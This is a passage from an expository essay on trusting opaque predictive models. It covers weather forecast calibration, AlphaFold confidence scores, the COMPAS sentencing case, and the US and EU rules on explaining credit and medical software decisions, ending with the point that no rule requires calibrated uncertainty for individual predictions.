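They refitted the four constants on the previous 60 days of forecasts and observations. Like recalibrating a sepsis score, this adjusts the probabilities without anyone having to understand the model. The corrected forecasts beat the recent measurements up to day 11. The physics-based system kept a small, statistically clear lead for the first four days, and the two were then about equal for most of the remaining period. Some overconfidence remained in both.

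Calibration also depends on what a network predicts and how far ahead. Lang and Magnusson report that the first version of AIFS ENS had too much spread for several measurements high in the atmosphere, the opposite of its fault at wind stations. Its forecasts at those heights were still up to 25% better than the physics-based system's. *FourCastNet 3* (2025) reports that Nvidia's network has too much spread six hours ahead and too little at 24 hours, then gradually improves.

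A newer research system has come closer to the ideal. *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End AI Weather Forecasting* (2026) reports the ratio of its ensemble's spread to the typical error of the ensemble's average, which should be 1. Over days 1 to 10, the ratio averaged 0.96 or 0.97 for five of six main variables and 0.92 for temperature near the ground. The two outer slots together held between 3.1% and 5.5% of observations on day 1, against an ideal of 4%.

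Frequent checks can give early warning of the failures that worry Grote, but they don't prevent them. AIFS ENS takes its starting conditions from the physics-based system. When ECMWF prepared an upgrade of that system, tests showed that the new starting conditions would increase the old network's errors in temperature near the ground by up to 20%. Clare, Hahner and colleagues describe in *Implementation of AIFS v2* how ECMWF retrained the network on data from the upgraded system, which removed nearly all of the added error. ECMWF then introduced both new versions on the same day. It could do this because it runs both systems, whereas a hospital that buys a new scanner may not know which of its models depend on the old one.

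Daily checks are also less informative about rare events. In April 2025, Storm Hans brought up to 446 mm of rain in 24 hours to parts of the southern Alps. Both systems gave early warning of a possible extreme event but underestimated the heaviest rain, and the network apparently underestimated it by more. Such storms are rare, so forecasters cannot tell from one autumn of ordinary weather whether forecasts of a 5% chance of extreme rain are calibrated.

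### Protein structures: a confidence score for each part

A protein is a chain of amino acids that usually folds into a particular shape, and determining that shape in a laboratory can take months or years. AlphaFold, a neural network from DeepMind, predicts the shape from the order of the amino acids. DeepMind has published the network's code and weights, but people still cannot follow how it gets from the sequence to the shape. Biologists use it anyway, and two of its creators, Demis Hassabis and John Jumper, shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

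Researchers trust AlphaFold partly because of a blind competition in 2020. Entrants predicted the shapes of proteins that laboratories had worked out but not yet published, and AlphaFold's predictions were far more accurate than any other entrant's. AlphaFold also gives each amino acid in a prediction a confidence score from 0 to 100, called pLDDT.

The score estimates another measure, lDDT, which compares a predicted structure with the real one. For each amino acid, lDDT takes the distances to its neighbours within 15 ångströms in the real structure (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre). It then averages the percentages of these distances that the prediction gets right to within 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 ångströms. If an amino acid has ten neighbours, and the prediction gets five, seven, nine and ten of the distances right at the four tolerances, its lDDT is (50 + 70 + 90 + 100) / 4 = 77.5.

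Nobody knows the real distances in a new protein, so AlphaFold learned to predict the lDDT, and this prediction is called the pLDDT. DeepMind describes a score above 90 as very high confidence, 70 to 90 as confident, 50 to 70 as low and below 50 as very low.

On average the score is well calibrated. In *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (2021), Jumper and colleagues compared predicted and actual scores for 10,795 protein chains and found that the best straight line was

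actual score = 0.997 × predicted score − 1.17

A chain with a predicted score of 80 would therefore have an actual score of about 79 on average. The correlation was 0.76, so many chains fell some distance from the line.

In *AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses and accelerate but do not replace experimental structure determination* (2023), Terwilliger and colleagues compared AlphaFold's predictions with experimental data from crystals. They found that roughly a tenth of the parts AlphaFold predicted with the highest confidence had errors too large for detailed work such as drug design.

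The score can mislead even when it is accurate, because it covers only an amino acid's immediate surroundings. If a protein has two rigid parts joined by a flexible link, both parts can score above 90 while their relative position is wrong. Biologists have to check a separate measure, the predicted aligned error, to see this. A low score can mean either that AlphaFold failed or that this part of the protein has no fixed shape. Some parts fold only when they attach to another molecule, and AlphaFold may show their folded shape with high confidence even though they are loose when the protein is alone.

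Mutations are a more serious problem for medicine. Changing one amino acid can stop a protein from folding and cause disease. Buel and Walters (2022), in *Can AlphaFold2 predict the impact of missense mutations on structure?*, gave AlphaFold sequences with mutations known to disrupt folding, and it still predicted the normal shape. A doctor who took that prediction as evidence that a patient's mutation was harmless could be badly wrong. But biologists usually treat a predicted structure as a hypothesis and test it in the laboratory before anyone's health depends on it, so the usual result of an error is a wasted experiment.

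### Sentencing: warnings in place of evidence

In 2013, prosecutors in La Crosse, Wisconsin, charged Eric Loomis in connection with a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part in the shooting but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The report prepared for his sentencing included scores from COMPAS, a commercial tool whose formula is secret, which rated him at high risk of reoffending. The judge cited this rating among his reasons for sentencing Loomis to six years in prison.

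Loomis appealed, arguing that he could not challenge the accuracy of a score when its owner would not reveal how it weighed his answers, and that a score based on groups of people denied him an individualized sentence. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected his appeal, reasoning that he could check the inputs, which came from his answers and public records, and that the judge had other reasons for the sentence.

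The court did limit how judges may use the score. They may not use it to decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long, and they must give independent reasons for the sentence. Reports that include COMPAS scores must also warn judges that:

- the formula is secret;
- the scores describe groups and cannot identify which individuals will reoffend;
- nobody had yet validated the tool on Wisconsin's population;
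- some studies have questioned whether it rates minority offenders as higher risk too often;
- its developers designed it for decisions after sentencing, such as supervision and treatment.

These warnings give a judge reasons for doubt but no way to tell how much to discount a particular score. Justice Shirley Abrahamson, who agreed with the outcome, complained that the court had repeatedly asked the lawyers how COMPAS worked and received few answers.

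Two years later, Dressel and Farid tested whether COMPAS's secret formula was more accurate than simpler methods. *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism* (2018) used the records of 7,214 defendants in Broward County, Florida, to check predictions of whether each would be arrested again within two years. COMPAS was right for 65.4% of them. A logistic regression using only age and number of prior convictions was right for 66.8% on held-out data. Dressel and Farid also gave short descriptions of 1,000 of the defendants to people recruited online, who presumably had no training in criminal justice. The majority vote of about 20 people per defendant was right 67% of the time, compared with 65.2% for COMPAS on the same defendants.

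The company replied that its risk model uses only six inputs and that most of the 137 items Dressel and Farid had counted serve other purposes, such as assessing what help an offender needs. That makes the similar accuracy less surprising, but it weakens the case for secrecy, since a formula with six inputs would be easy to read. The result for the online volunteers is less secure, because they learned after each answer whether they had been right. In *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020) found that people predicted less accurately than algorithms when they got no such feedback, which judges rarely get.

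A readable formula would not end the dispute about race. ProPublica reported in 2016 that among defendants who were not arrested again, COMPAS labelled 45% of Black defendants as higher risk, compared with 23% of white ones. Dressel and Farid's two-input model had a similar gap, partly because Black defendants had more prior convictions on average. But with a readable formula, a defendant could see how many points each conviction added and argue that this was unfair, which Loomis could not do.

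Sentencing is the most disputed of the four cases. People accept the opacity of drugs, weather forecasts and AlphaFold because no intelligible alternative has yet matched their results, or because nobody knows how to remove it. The COMPAS risk score is opaque because of a business decision, and a formula with two inputs predicts about as well. Its predictions are also harder to check, because people in prison have little chance to commit the predicted crimes and nobody learns whether they would have committed them if released. Even for people who are free, the records show arrests, which depend partly on where the police patrol. When the score is wrong, the person harmed is a defendant who objected to it rather than someone who chose to use it.

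### Advertising and recommendation

People argue much less about opacity when a shop or video service uses a model to choose what to show customers. A bad film suggestion wastes a few seconds of the viewer's time, and the company sees almost immediately whether anyone clicked. It can show one model's choices to a random half of its users and another's to the rest, and have a usable comparison within days. This works well for the errors that clicks measure, but it doesn't show whether people later regret what they watched or bought.

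## Lending and medical software: where the law asks for reasons

Eric Loomis could not find out how COMPAS had weighed his answers. An American who is refused a loan has a stronger claim to an explanation, because since the 1970s federal law has required lenders to give reasons. Medical software falls under different rules, some of which allow test results in place of reasons.

### Turning a credit score into reasons

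Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its main regulation, Regulation B, a lender that refuses an application must give the principal reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. The reasons must be specific, so the lender cannot just say that the applicant failed to reach the required score. Under the official commentary, lenders must name the factors they actually scored, even when an applicant may not see how a factor such as the age of a car relates to repaying a loan. They do not have to explain how or why the factor counted against the applicant. The commentary also suggests that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help.

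The commentary describes two acceptable ways to find the reasons. The lender can compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who only just passed, or with the average for all applicants. In both cases the reasons are the factors with the largest shortfalls. Here is an invented scorecard with a pass mark of 200:

| Factor | Applicant | Average of those who just passed | Shortfall | Average of all applicants | Shortfall |
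|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 45 | 50 | 5 | 80 | 35 |
| Share of card limits used | 20 | 45 | 25 | 50 | 30 |
| Length of credit history | 30 | 40 | 10 | 45 | 15 |
| Recent credit applications | 35 | 35 | 0 | 40 | 5 |
| Income compared with debts | 50 | 32 | −18 | 35 | −15 |
| Total | 180 | 202 | 22 | 250 | 70 |

If the lender gives two reasons, under the first method they are high card use and a short credit history, and under the second they are late payments and high card use. The applicant sees only the reasons, not the points, and so cannot tell which problem to fix first. If the applicant's card use matched that of people who narrowly passed, the total would rise to 205, which is enough to pass. Matching their payment history would add only five points.

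### Reasons from an opaque model

This subtraction works because a scorecard, like the GAM for pneumonia, adds up one number per factor. In an opaque model, the effect of one factor can depend on the others. Suppose boosted trees give an applicant a 20% risk of default and a typical applicant 5%. Changing only the applicant's card use to the typical level would lower the risk to 10%, and changing only the late payments would lower it to 8%.

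If we start from the typical applicant and add this person's card use, the risk rises by three percentage points. Adding the late payments then raises it by another 12. In the opposite order, late payments add five points and card use adds ten. Shapley values, a common post-hoc method, average the two orders and attribute 8.5 points to late payments and 6.5 to card use. This convention is reasonable, but another could list card use as the first reason instead.

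The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) used to take a strict view of such models. In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), it told lenders that they had to give specific reasons however complex their algorithms were, and that not understanding their own model was no defence. In a warning close to Rudin's objection, it added that post-hoc explanations only approximate a model, and that lenders might be unable to check the approximation if the model was hard to interpret.

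In a second circular, released in September 2023, the CFPB said that lenders using artificial intelligence could not tick reasons on the bureau's sample form if those reasons did not accurately describe the decision. A lender that cut someone's credit limit because of their spending, for instance, would probably have to give more detail than "purchasing history".

The CFPB has withdrawn both circulars. Its *Withdrawn Guidance* page gives 12 May 2025 as the withdrawal date for the first, and Forvis Mazars' *The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules* (2025) includes the second in the same mass withdrawal. The bureau said the withdrawal is "not necessarily final", according to America's Credit Unions' *Withdrawn! Sixty-Seven Pieces of Guidance Withdrawn by the CFPB*. Withdrawing guidance cannot repeal a statute or a regulation, so lenders with opaque models still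 owe applicants specific reasons, but they no longer have the bureau's account of how it would judge those reasons.

Regulation B requires much less evidence that a score is accurate. Its main statistical test applies to scoring systems that use the applicant's age. Developers must validate these systems when they build them and periodically afterward. An applicant can therefore receive truthful reasons from a model that predicts badly.

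### The FICO challenge

In 2018 FICO, the company behind the most widely used American credit scores, ran a public competition on explaining credit decisions. It released records of about 10,000 people who had applied for a credit line secured on their home, with 23 inputs taken mostly from credit reports. Entrants had to predict who would fall at least 90 days behind on a payment within two years. The organisers expected them to build an opaque model and then explain it.

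A team including Rudin built a readable model instead. In *An Interpretable Model with Globally Consistent Explanations for Credit Risk*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2018) describe how it works. The model sorts the inputs into groups, such as those about late payments. Within each group it gives points for each input, adds them and converts the sum into a risk between 0 and 1. It then weights the groups' risks, adds those and converts the total into a final risk:

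group risk rₖ = σ(bₖ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ))

final risk = σ(β₀ + Σ βₖrₖ)

Here σ is the logistic function, and each f is a step function that assigns points to ranges of one input. A loan officer can see which group of inputs raised the risk and which input in that group was responsible.

The model was right for a little under three-quarters of applicants, about the same as the neural networks and other opaque models the team tried. This also supports Rudin's claim about tables of meaningful inputs, although one data set of modest size cannot establish it for lending in general. The team also could not test the pretrained models that now lead the rankings, because they did not exist yet.

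The team also produced short rules as explanations. For example, a rule might be that the model predicted high risk for everyone in the data with a short credit history and several recent late payments. The program searched for rules that held for every matching person in the data, whereas a post-hoc explanation need not hold for everyone who matches it. The entry did not win the main prize, but FICO gave it a separate award after its own evaluation. The winners, from IBM, also used a readable model made of rules.

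### What European lenders must tell an applicant

The European Union's rule covers many automated decisions besides loans. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. Article 15 gives people subject to such decisions a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

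A woman whose loan application had failed asked SCHUFA, a German credit agency, how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA gave her the score and a general outline of the method, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It argued that it only calculated the probability that a person would repay, and that the bank decided whether to lend.

In December 2023 the Court of Justice ruled (case C-634/21) that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant would have nobody to ask for an explanation, because the bank does not know how the agency calculated the score and the agency could say it had made no decision. Such scoring is lawful only under one of the GDPR's exceptions, such as explicit consent or a law with suitable safeguards. The Court said those safeguards should include appropriate statistical methods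 and steps to reduce errors, so the ruling concerns accuracy as well as reasons. It did not set a minimum accuracy or require agencies to publish their accuracy.

That left open how much an agency has to explain. The next case, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), concerned a woman who could not get a €10-a-month mobile phone contract because an automated check had found her credit inadequate. In February 2025 the Court decided that she was entitled to a concise, easily understood explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough.

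The Court suggested that it might be enough to show how far different personal data would have changed the result. A lender could tell the applicant in the invented scorecard that using less of her card limits would have raised her score from 180 points to 205. That is more useful than the two American reasons, and a lender can often calculate it for an opaque model too. But it describes only one change to one person's data, and would not reveal a fault elsewhere in the model.

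The Court also rejected an automatic exemption for trade secrets. A company that claims a trade secret must show the information to the data protection authority or the court, which then decides how much the applicant should see. Loomis had no such procedure. The reasoning in SCHUFA might extend to a vendor's medical risk score if a hospital followed the score almost automatically, but the Court has not decided that question.

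### Software that an American doctor can review

American law treats some medical software less strictly if it gives doctors reasons. In 2016 Congress excluded certain decision-support software from the definition of a medical device, which means that its makers do not need permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to sell it. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the current guidance, dates from 29 January 2026 and is not binding. It explains the four conditions that software must meet:

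1. It does not analyse a medical image, a signal from a diagnostic test or a pattern of repeated measurements.
2. It works with ordinary medical information, such as symptoms, single test results and clinical guidelines.
3. It supports a health professional's decision without replacing or directing their judgement.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis of each recommendation independently, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

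To meet the fourth condition, the FDA recommends that developers state the software's purpose, intended patients and inputs, and describe in plain language how they built and validated the algorithm. Doctors should be able to judge whether the data resemble their own patients. For each patient, the software should also show relevant facts and any inputs that are missing or look wrong. The FDA expects this even if the software is complex or proprietary.

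One of its examples is a program that recommends next steps after a mammogram, based on the patient's record and the radiologist's written report. The developer trained it on 100,000 cases from ten clinics and disclosed its purpose, intended patients and overall performance. The program still fails the fourth condition because doctors cannot see which information it used, how independent the test data were or which variables influenced the recommendation.

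The condition does not require an intelligible model. The guidance lists machine learning among the methods a developer can describe, and it sets no standard for how faithfully a list of influential variables must reflect what the model did. A developer could therefore try to satisfy the FDA with a post-hoc explanation, which may be wrong for a particular patient.

Urgency also affects whether software counts as a device. According to the guidance, people under time pressure are more likely to follow a machine's advice without considering other information, so an alert for sepsis or stroke is a device even if it gives reasons. Similarly, software that predicts a heart attack or stroke within the next 24 hours remains under FDA oversight, while a program that estimates longer-term cardiovascular risk from blood pressure, smoking and similar facts may avoid it.

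The second program benefits from a January 2026 change. Software that offers only one recommendation does not strictly meet the third condition, but the FDA now says it will not enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. McDermott Will & Schulte's *FDA loosens the reins* (2026) describes the new guidance as part of a more hands-off approach that lets more products reach the market without review.

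The exemption is based on the assumption that a doctor who can see the reasons for a recommendation will catch a bad one. The pneumonia team did notice the asthma rule, but it was studying the model closely, and clinicians in the JAMA experiment did not reliably resist a biased model even when heat maps showed the bias. A readable model for a non-urgent decision could qualify for the exemption and be used with a similar fault, without any regulator having examined its performance first.

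### Image readers approved on their results

A network that analyzes X-rays or retinal photographs fails the first condition, so it is regulated as a device even if it explains its outputs well. Its maker has to show the FDA how well it performs but does not have to make it intelligible. Makers bring most of these products to market by showing that they are substantially equivalent to a device already on sale.

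A new kind of device needs a different route. In 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, the first system to detect diabetic retinopathy without a doctor interpreting the image. Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018), in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, tested it at ten American clinics against grading by a specialist reading centre. These are the results for the 819 patients with complete data:

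| | Disease needing referral | No such disease | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| System said "refer" | 173 | 65 | 238 |
| System said "negative" | 25 | 556 | 581 |
| Total | 198 | 621 | 819 |

The system found 87% of the patients who needed referral and cleared 90% of the others, exceeding the targets set before the trial. London wanted this kind of evidence for opaque models.

Many devices have had weaker tests. *How medical AI devices are evaluated* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2021) examined 130 devices that the FDA cleared or approved between 2015 and 2020. For 126 of them, the public summaries described only retrospective studies, which use data collected before the evaluation. Most of the 130 summaries did not report a test at more than one site, the kind of test that exposed the shortcuts in the COVID-19 networks.

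### Labels in health records

Hospitals briefly had another source of information about predictive models. Starting in January 2025, a federal rule required certified health record software to provide a label for any predictive tool it offered. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), the label has 31 items, including who built and paid for the tool, its intended patients, its known risks, its training data, how well it performs and how its developer will monitor it. Users had to be able to reach a plain-language version on the screen or through a link, according to HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024).

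The label described a model as a whole and did not give reasons for individual predictions. A hospital considering the Epic sepsis model could still have used the label to ask how Epic had defined sepsis in its tests and whether patients at the test sites resembled the hospital's own.

The government has abolished the requirement. National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* (2026) reports that the final rule, HTI-5, appeared on 28 October 2026 with an effective date of 28 December. It removes the labels and developers' duty to manage the risks of their predictive tools. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which wrote the rule, relied partly on developers' reports that most clinicians did not engage with the information.

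That is a fair objection to labels as a safeguard on the ward, since a busy doctor is unlikely to read 31 items before answering an alert. The objection is weaker when the readers are the people who choose and monitor software. The American Hospital Association asked ONC to keep the requirement, according to TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule* (2026).

Hospitals can still demand the same information when they buy software. Legal 500's *ONC's HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026) advises them to review their contracts, because they will now have to negotiate for many features that certification used to guarantee. This makes Kelly's proposal for contracts with a promised level of calibration more relevant, though a small hospital may have little power to insist on such a contract. FDA requirements still apply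 to tools that count as devices.

### The European AI Act

The EU's AI Act applies one set of requirements to "high-risk" systems in many sectors, including those used for credit scoring and emergency patient triage. Other medical software is high-risk if medical device law requires an outside body to assess it, as it does for most diagnostic software.

Articles 13, 14 and 15 matter most here. Article 13 requires a system to be transparent enough for its users to interpret the output and use it properly. The instructions must state the system's purpose, limitations and tested accuracy and, where appropriate, its performance for particular groups. Article 14 requires oversight by people who can understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias and override the output. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy throughout the system's life, but what counts as appropriate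 depends on the use.

An opaque model such as a deep network could still comply with these rules if its instructions, testing and oversight were good enough. As with the American exemption, much depends on whether a doctor can recognise a wrong answer, which is hard to ensure through written instructions.

Under Article 86 of the Act, a person seriously affected by a decision based on one of the listed high-risk uses also has a right to ask the organisation using the system to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This right covers loan applicants and patients sorted by an emergency triage system. It generally does not cover patients diagnosed with the help of an image reader, because that software is high-risk under the separate provision for regulated products.

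The main duties do not apply yet. An amendment that entered into force in July 2026 postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for regulated products such as medical devices. Until then, Europeans have to rely on the GDPR and on medical device law, which already requires clinical evidence that a device is safe and performs as intended.

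### The number that no rule requires

The rules ask for different combinations of reasons and evidence, but none of them generally requires a calibrated confidence score for the individual prediction:

| Rule | Reasons for the individual result | Evidence of accuracy | Uncertainty of the individual prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| US lending (Regulation B) | Principal reasons | Mainly for scores that use age | Not required |
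| EU data protection (GDPR) | How the person's data led to the result | Sound statistical methods, but no published figure | Not required |
| US decision support exempt from device rules | Basis of the recommendation | Description of validation, without FDA review | Missing or faulty inputs only |
| US medical devices | Not required | Tests reviewed by the FDA | No general requirement |
| US health record labels, now abolished | Not required | Developer's description | Not required |
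| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | For the listed uses | Accuracy stated in the instructions | Not required |

The FDA comes closest to asking for a measure of confidence when it requests that exempt software show what is unknown about a patient. A warning that a blood test is missing is useful, but the doctor still doesn't know how much less reliable the prediction has become. Model uncertainty can also be high when every input is present.

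Some rules require lenders to disclose a number that looks like a confidence score. An American lender that uses a credit score to refuse an application generally has to disclose the score and the range of possible scores. That range is the scale's minimum and maximum, such as 300 to 850, so it is the same for every applicant scored on that scale and doesn't measure the uncertainty in any one applicant's score.

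The omission matters because uncertainty differs from person to person. *How Costly is Noise?* (Blattner and Nelson, 2021) found that American credit scores predict default less accurately for disadvantaged groups, largely because their credit files contain less information. An applicant who falls below the cutoff because their file contains little information might deserve a second look, but the lender need not include the estimate's uncertainty in its reasons.

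In the IDx-DR trial, 25 of the 581 patients with a negative result, or about 4%, had disease that needed referral. All 581 received the same answer, whether the photograph looked clearly healthy or fell just short of a referral. A calibrated score could have helped a clinic choose which negative results to recheck.

A legal duty to print a percentage would not be enough unless developers and hospitals also had to check its calibration.
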